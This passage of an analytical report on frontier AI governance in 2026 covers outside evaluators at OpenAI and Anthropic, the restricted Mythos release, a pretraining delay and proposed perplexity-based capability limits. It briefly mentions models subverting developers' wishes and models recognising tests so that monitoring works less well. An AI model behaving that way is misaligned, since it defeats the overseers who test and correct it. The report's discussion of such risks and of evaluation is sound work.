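| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
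| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' wishes, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. Testing the third claim is especially useful to outsiders, because only someone with access to internal records could check it.

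Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment. It and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, partly on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire is more like a contractor helping to debug models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### How far the access falls short of an employee's

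Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears that architectural details could leak, since METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. It encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

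The restrictions at OpenAI are tighter. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides source code, training data, unfinished models and records from monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can choose which staff they speak to. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Assessors also have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work informally.

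Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, but there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can report that OpenAI declined and explain how the gap limits the conclusions.

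Three former OpenAI safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation consider these terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three researchers have direct knowledge but also a grievance, because OpenAI dismissed them, reportedly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration.

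OpenAI's explanations are that these agreements are a first phase, that norms for this kind of assessment have yet to develop, and that it needs to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. However, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

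A bigger gap is in what the assessors examine. Amodei's first step has evaluators check whether a lab follows its own safety practices and commitments, but Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. He thinks neither lab has given evaluators employee-like access, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect. Judging by the published terms, Anthropic has come considerably closer with METR, but not with its other evaluators.

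Full access could be a strong signal, because a careless lab has more to lose from outsiders reading its records. But if a lab chooses the questions, it can direct assessors to areas where it expects to do well, so a careless lab can grant access with almost as little risk as a careful one. Recruits, customers and journalists will find it easier to see that a lab has evaluators than to compare seven sets of terms. The race to the top may therefore be more likely to get labs to appoint outside evaluators than to make the evaluations rigorous.

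### The argument over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

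Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

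Both companies feared that someone working inside could carry valuable information to a rival. The talks covered having lab employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These precautions would protect secrets, but the first could discourage staff from speaking freely and the second would make it harder to compare labs.

Redactions can also leave a report's conclusions without visible support, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic's research pace. The details of a training method, for example, may explain why a model is dangerous but also be useful to a rival lab. METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, but it cannot reveal what was removed. Apollo has a similar right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding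 is unfavourable.

Evaluators may also hold back without any formal restriction, because labs decide whether to invite them again. METR and Redwood Research originally had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but eventually had six over three visits. They received fuller records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

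More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff.

### Who pays, and who can stop a model

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models and free use of them. Individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund METR, which in August reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Either lab can therefore withdraw the access METR's work depends on, though it can't threaten METR's income.

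Faculty is less clearly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort to develop new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore damage its parent's relationship with an important partner, though this doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be biased.

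None of the published terms allows an evaluator to stop training or block a release, so an unfavourable review can leave a product untouched. In May, when Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from that model or a weaker one automating research. METR's original review found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

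The companies still hold the power to delay a model. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board has formally requested a delay twice, according to court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. The testimony does not include the dates or reasons. An evaluator could give the committee evidence to influence such a decision, but the committee would be free to disregard it.

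Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits in that a bank, like an AI lab, understands its own risks better than any outsider does. But bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he had already called in June for a government agency able to block dangerous models.

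### What the government added

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to NDTV Profit. The one-page document contains four safety measures, including internal controls, independent evaluation and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. None of the reported measures limits how fast a company can develop models, so Meta could sign without accepting the slowdown that Zuckerberg thought unnecessary.

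The accord extended the idea of outside evaluation beyond the two leaders, to companies that had less reason to copy Anthropic. But Reuters notes that it did not specify how to conduct the evaluations, so each signatory can choose its own evaluators and terms. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, which are weaker than what Altman had promised.

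The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency can compel companies to produce documents, which no invited evaluator can do. But it mainly enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and it has no general power to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

### How rivalry affected access

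Rivalry probably explains why Altman matched Anthropic's promise on the same day. Its role in the agreements that followed is less clear, because OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack, the accord and public officials. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed the week of the company's November announcement, is unlikely to have prompted the four detailed agreements, which would have taken longer than that to negotiate.

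Anthropic's terms with METR also gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to. Without those terms, OpenAI's offer to give four teams access to unreleased models would have looked generous. If Anthropic now widens SecureBio's rights, or OpenAI broadens its second round in 2027, the other company will face the same comparison. The race to the top is working much as Amodei describes, although the first attempt to copy a rival's terms produced weaker ones.

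The same rivalry makes secrets more valuable, since a technique worth only three weeks of progress could put either company ahead. Each has good reason to worry about an evaluator who also visits the other. The two labs have cooperated more easily where no secrets were at stake. In August 2025 they published results from safety tests each had run on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own. A rival is a knowledgeable tester with a strong incentive to find faults, but neither company could safely let the other inspect its unreleased models or training methods.

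METR is the only named evaluator with agreements at both labs, so it could in principle judge whether their precautions are comparable. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on that kind of evidence about competitors, and OpenAI complained in November that it lacked such evidence. But METR's team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements and keeps its work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Each lab can read what METR publishes about its rival, after the rival's redactions.

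## Two delays by Anthropic in 2026

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, but most of what is known about the company's two longest delays of 2026 comes from Anthropic. In the spring it withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from the public while selected organisations used it to repair their software. In the autumn it postponed the first stage of training for its next model. Anthropic gave up sales during the first delay and is giving up research time during the second, so the two affect its race with OpenAI differently.

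### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes Project Glasswing, the closed programme through which Anthropic made Mythos available to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

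Amodei gave an earlier starting date in October, in a post on X replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The post listed nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

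| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Had its first Mythos-class models | Nobody has done so publicly |
| 7 April | Announced Mythos Preview and gave about 50 partners access | The partners, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested it |
| 2 June | Extended access to about 150 more organisations | The new partners |
| 9 June | Released Claude Fable 5, the first public Mythos-class model | Anyone |

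The June expansion covered more than 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got around the access restrictions and reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

The four months from February to June are probably an overestimate of the delay, because Anthropic, like any lab, would have needed some weeks to test the finished Mythos model and prepare to sell it. The nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release are a safer estimate of the time the restrictions added.

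### How large the lead was

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's own test results give some support for a lead. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) lists Mythos at 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 57.7%. The scores were much closer on a mathematics olympiad, where Mythos scored 97.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%.

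The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's internal capability scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that the conversion meant much, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it probably did.

Release dates give another rough estimate of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored less than a point below Fable 5 on Epoch's index. If the February models were already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had them eight to twelve weeks before GPT-5.5 launched, which loosely fits "several months". But this compares one lab's private model with the other's public one. In March, OpenAI was already setting aside computing power for Spud, the unreleased model that became GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's lead in internal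 models was probably shorter.

By June, Fable 5 led the index by about three weeks of progress. Anthropic had therefore given up most of whatever public lead it could have had in the spring, but it could still use the model in its own research, which a restricted release does not affect.

### Caution, marketing or a shortage of computers

Partners' results are the best evidence that the danger was real. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's account partly because the largest technology and security companies had agreed to cooperate. He argued that the effort would quickly have backfired if the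 claims were false.

Sceptics mostly questioned Anthropic's motive. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding software flaws or published its false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be harmless. Without those figures, outsiders could tell that Mythos found many real flaws, but not how much better it was than the tools security teams already had.

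Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. Three days before the announcement, it stopped customers from using ordinary Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and a manager said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". R&D World notes that the Claude website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or more than a day of downtime.

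A shortage of machines matters to the cost of the delay as well as the motive for it. Romero (2026) reasoned in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that a company giving up so much money must have a good reason. But if Anthropic could not have served many more customers, it gave up less money than he supposed. Its sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters while it was holding Mythos back. They might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but only if Anthropic had enough machines to run it.

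The test results make it hard to dismiss the restrictions as a marketing invention. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic accepted a large loss for safety, because a careless lab that was short of computers might also have limited the model to a few big customers and said it was being cautious.

### How OpenAI answered

Within about a week of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it too planned to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. Big Technology saw this as the start of a trend but gave no evidence that Mythos prompted OpenAI's plan. OpenAI was building similar capabilities and had its own reasons to keep them from criminals.

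OpenAI released its main model, GPT-5.5, to the public 16 days after the Mythos announcement and led the public rankings until June. Anthropic's example may have influenced how OpenAI handled hacking tools, but it had no visible effect on OpenAI's pace.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers, Axios reported at the time. This costs less than withholding a whole model because the lab can still sell everything else the model does. Anthropic had moved in the same direction in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards. Because a precaution like this costs less, rivals can copy it more easily, and it gives outsiders weaker evidence of how careful the lab is.

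### Why defenders might get the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., July 2026) models the choice Anthropic faced. A lab has a new AI model that helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The lab can release the model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to defenders some number of weeks before attackers can get it.

Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In the model, each step has a fixed chance of success every week, and a better AI model raises that chance. The average time for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so a step with a 25% chance averages four weeks.

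If both sides work continuously on a single flaw and the attacker finds it independently, the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview, imply the following average times.

| Who has Mythos | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
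| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both attackers and defenders speeds up both, but it doubles the attackers' head start, partly because Mythos improved most at writing exploits, where its weekly chance of success rose from 14% to 26%. Withholding the model from everyone leaves defenders as far behind as before, and they get ahead only if they have access before attackers do.

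The head start reduces attacks but doesn't end them. About 11% of users install a patch each week, so only around a sixth of users have it when the attacker in the last row is ready. Attackers can also study a shipped patch to work out which flaw it repairs. In the researchers' main case, with two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. It lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 with a release to everyone to 0.27.

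The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for that particular length. Landolt and colleagues based the weekly chances on estimates that five simulated experts, all run on the same language model, made from benchmark results, rather than on direct measurement. When the researchers varied those estimates within the experts' range of disagreement, early access for defenders was still the best choice for Mythos in 95% of cases. With only one flaw, however, the typical best window was 12 weeks. The result also depends on the cost of each week's delay, which the researchers had to choose because no lab publishes it.

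Anthropic's partners had a head start of about nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. The real head start was probably longer, because Fable 5's safeguards kept some of its hacking ability from the public, whereas in the theoretical model a public release gives attackers all of it. A head start also ends when someone else builds an equivalent. Constantin reports that in October, about six months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

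The paper models only one lab and leaves competition for future work. A close rival would shorten the window in two ways. First, each week of delay costs more when customers can go elsewhere, and in the model a higher cost of delay means a shorter window. Second, if the rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, attackers can use that model instead, and the defenders' advantage disappears. The paper also assumes that the lab counts defenders' losses as its own, so a lab that cared only about profit would choose a shorter window or none.

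### The training run moved to January

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. The run would begin at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

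He announced several other measures at the same time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

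Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment. He wants the law to impose a longer one on every frontier lab.

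The wait slows research only slightly, because researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model made research 10% faster than the old one, then 14 days without it would set the work back by about 1.3 days. Four such models a year would set Anthropic back by less than a week in total. The setback would be larger if each new model sped up research much more than the last, which is the situation the rule is meant for. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei does not say who will check that the company observes the 14 days.

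### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, close to the two-point gap between the two labs' best models in early September. At the faster pace of the autumn, it would be closer to four points. A difference of 1.7 points is well within the index's margin of error.

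The true loss is smaller because research has not stopped. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale work continues and will offset part of the delay, though far from all of it. Researchers usually test new methods in small experiments before using them in a large run. Suppose half of a lab's progress comes from better methods and half from bigger runs, and work on methods continues at full speed. The model that starts training in January then benefits from six more weeks of work on methods than it would have in November, and the loss is about 0.9 points instead of 1.7. Moving more than 100 people to safety work increases the loss, because some of them would otherwise have been improving those methods.

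The computers need not be idle either. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time for later training that it would have done anyway. METR found that three internal models completed training between July and October, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that it happened. A lab with enough machines can also run both stages at once.

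OpenAI's training pauses in the summer and autumn lasted a total of 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic's delay. The two are hard to compare because they stopped different stages of training. But if each lab lost roughly the time it reports, Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI rather than the full six.

### What investors had already read

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it sold them shares. It published the prospectus on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The listing raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

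| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting model weights and other secrets from theft | The same, and better alignment |
| How Anthropic presented it | A risk to revenue and to its position against rivals | A higher standard of safety |

Anthropic had therefore decided on the delay by late October, before both the original start date and its listing. Press reports that it had "halted" training were misleading, because the run had not begun. The essay gave a more precise length for the delay and added alignment as a reason. The published documents do not show whether Anthropic left alignment out of the prospectus because theft was easier to explain to investors, or whether it broadened the delay's purpose later.

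Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company would accept outside evaluators even if no other lab did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is a modest exception, since Anthropic made it without a matching promise from anyone. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on superintelligence within hours of the essay, but no matching delay appears in the published accounts.

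### Who can confirm the original date

Outsiders cannot measure a delay because they cannot see the date the lab would otherwise have kept. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the November plan and the January start, and that it alone decides when the extra work is good enough. For Mythos, though, the partners could at least confirm that a working model existed in April.

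METR is better placed than anyone else outside Anthropic to measure the restraint. Its staff were working inside the company when it filed the prospectus, and they could look for the original schedule in planning documents or bookings of computing time. But the schedule alone would not be enough, because large projects often slip, and a run planned for November might have started in December without any new safety standard. METR would also need to show that Anthropic was ready to start and chose to wait.

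Anthropic's basic claim that it delayed something is more credible because it appears in a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements there. Even Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts the claim for this reason. Anthropic also had little reason to invent a delay in the prospectus, where it told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The delay looked like a weakness there, so the claim deserves more trust than if Anthropic had made it only in the essay, where it made the company look responsible.

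But liability covers only what Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, where "more than a month" and "recently" are vague and alignment is not mentioned as a purpose. Companies also tend to list every possible danger before they sell shares, because a warning protects them if something goes wrong. Risks fill nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The disclosure is good evidence that a delay took place, but it does not oblige Anthropic to delay again or to spend the six weeks well.

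The stated purpose makes the delay weaker evidence of caution, because a lab that cared only about profit might also accept a month's delay to stop a rival or a foreign government from stealing its most valuable asset. Work on alignment is a better signal because a careless lab would value it less, but the essay is the only evidence for that part of the plan. The staff transfers may prove more informative, since more than 100 people know whether their jobs have changed and some will eventually talk.

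### Whether shareholders make restraint more expensive

On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay or didn't mind it, because they had known about it for five weeks and the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy.

A six-week delay would probably cost shareholders little. If the next model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10% from their October run rate, the delay would postpone about $0.9 billion of revenue, less than 0.1% of the company's market value. A delay long enough for OpenAI to win over large customers permanently would cost them much more. Investors therefore have little reason to object to a delay unless it is long enough to risk losing those customers.

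They have few means of preventing either. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely control the company, according to Mowshowitz, and it reported about $131 billion in cash even before the listing. Neither fully protects the company, which needs fast-growing sales to pay for its computing commitments. A falling share price would also make it harder to keep employees, many of whom hold shares.

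The larger pressure may come from what Anthropic told investors about its strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A 14-day wait barely interferes with that plan, but a wait of several months would conflict with what shareholders had paid for, so it would be a much stronger signal than either of the 2026 delays.

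## OpenAI's proposal for common limits, and competition law

In November 2026 both leading companies proposed limits that would apply to every frontier lab, so that none would have to slow down alone. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested how labs might measure such a limit. On 30 November, OpenAI published two principles for common standards, and Amodei published five for legislation. In the United States, though, competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law.

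### Perplexity as a yardstick

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text by giving every possible next token a probability. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how well it predicts a test text. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

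Suppose a model gave the right answer probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% at three successive points. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 0.92, is the loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss as log-perplexity, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The perplexities below assume the standard natural logarithm.

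| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
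| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's score improved from about 0.87 in February to 0.76 in November. At that rate, it would release a model that scores 0.68 to 0.70 between April and June 2027, and it already has an unreleased model that scores better than 0.76.

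He wants labs to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One improvement he would consider sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects existing methods of checking alignment to work less well on stronger models, partly because those models will more often recognise that they are being tested. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested a similar idea in May 2023, a collective cap on the yearly growth of AI capability.

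Pachocki worries most about AI that discovers better pretraining methods. He thinks many such discoveries in quick succession are conceivable as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably couldn't keep up. He attributes the sharp improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

### What the number misses

Labs split text into tokens differently, which changes perplexity even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models each give a certain word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its perplexity is 2. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, which would remove this difference.

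Dividing by length would not correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, whatever its other abilities. Pachocki himself says code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason.

Microsoft has made the only direct comparison between companies so far. Mowshowitz reports that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and has access to OpenAI's test data. A comparison that included Anthropic and Google would need a test text that none of the labs had seen, and someone they all trusted to run it on their unreleased models.

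A limit based on perplexity would also miss progress made after pretraining, including gains from reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scores little better on OpenAI's chart than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If labs had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have released nearly all its reasoning models up to the end of 2025. Pachocki concedes the point and proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements.

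The chart may be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz says it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

A limit would also give a lab near the threshold a reason to want a bad score, the reverse of the usual incentive. To get one, the lab might leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. An assessor might catch this by inspecting the training data, but not from the published number alone.

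### Whether disclosure calms a race

Frontier labs normally treat these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The formal models differ on whether that makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises when teams know each other's capability, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

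The models differ mainly in whether a rival can react. Teams in Armstrong's model choose a level of safety once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other at any time.

The two models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how far apart they are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether the other has changed pace. A single perplexity score reveals only how far along a lab is, which is the kind of information that increases danger in Armstrong's model. Regular scores would also show how fast the lab is progressing.

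OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few weeks and neither has won outright, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits better at present. It would stop fitting if one lab built a model that improved its successors so fast that nobody could catch up, because the rival would have no later round in which to respond. If both labs knew they were level just before that point, they could become reckless. Disclosure therefore seems more useful if it starts early and comes with an agreed limit.

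Such an agreement would need precise figures. If both labs promised to halve the 2026 rate of improvement and reported every three months, a lab that secretly continued at the full rate would be only about 0.02 ahead of the agreed path at its next report. A measurement error of that size would either hide the breach or make a compliant lab appear to be in breach.

Anthropic has learned where OpenAI stands but has so far published no equivalent figures. Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR both want other labs to follow OpenAI's example. Mowshowitz thinks American securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. If Anthropic has still not published its figures after that date, the legal explanation will be much weaker.

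### Two principles and five

In an OpenAI post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman made Pachocki's idea company policy. The first principle is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

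NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

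Amodei's proposal is more detailed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five parts of the law he wants, which would cover only frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
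2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
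5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

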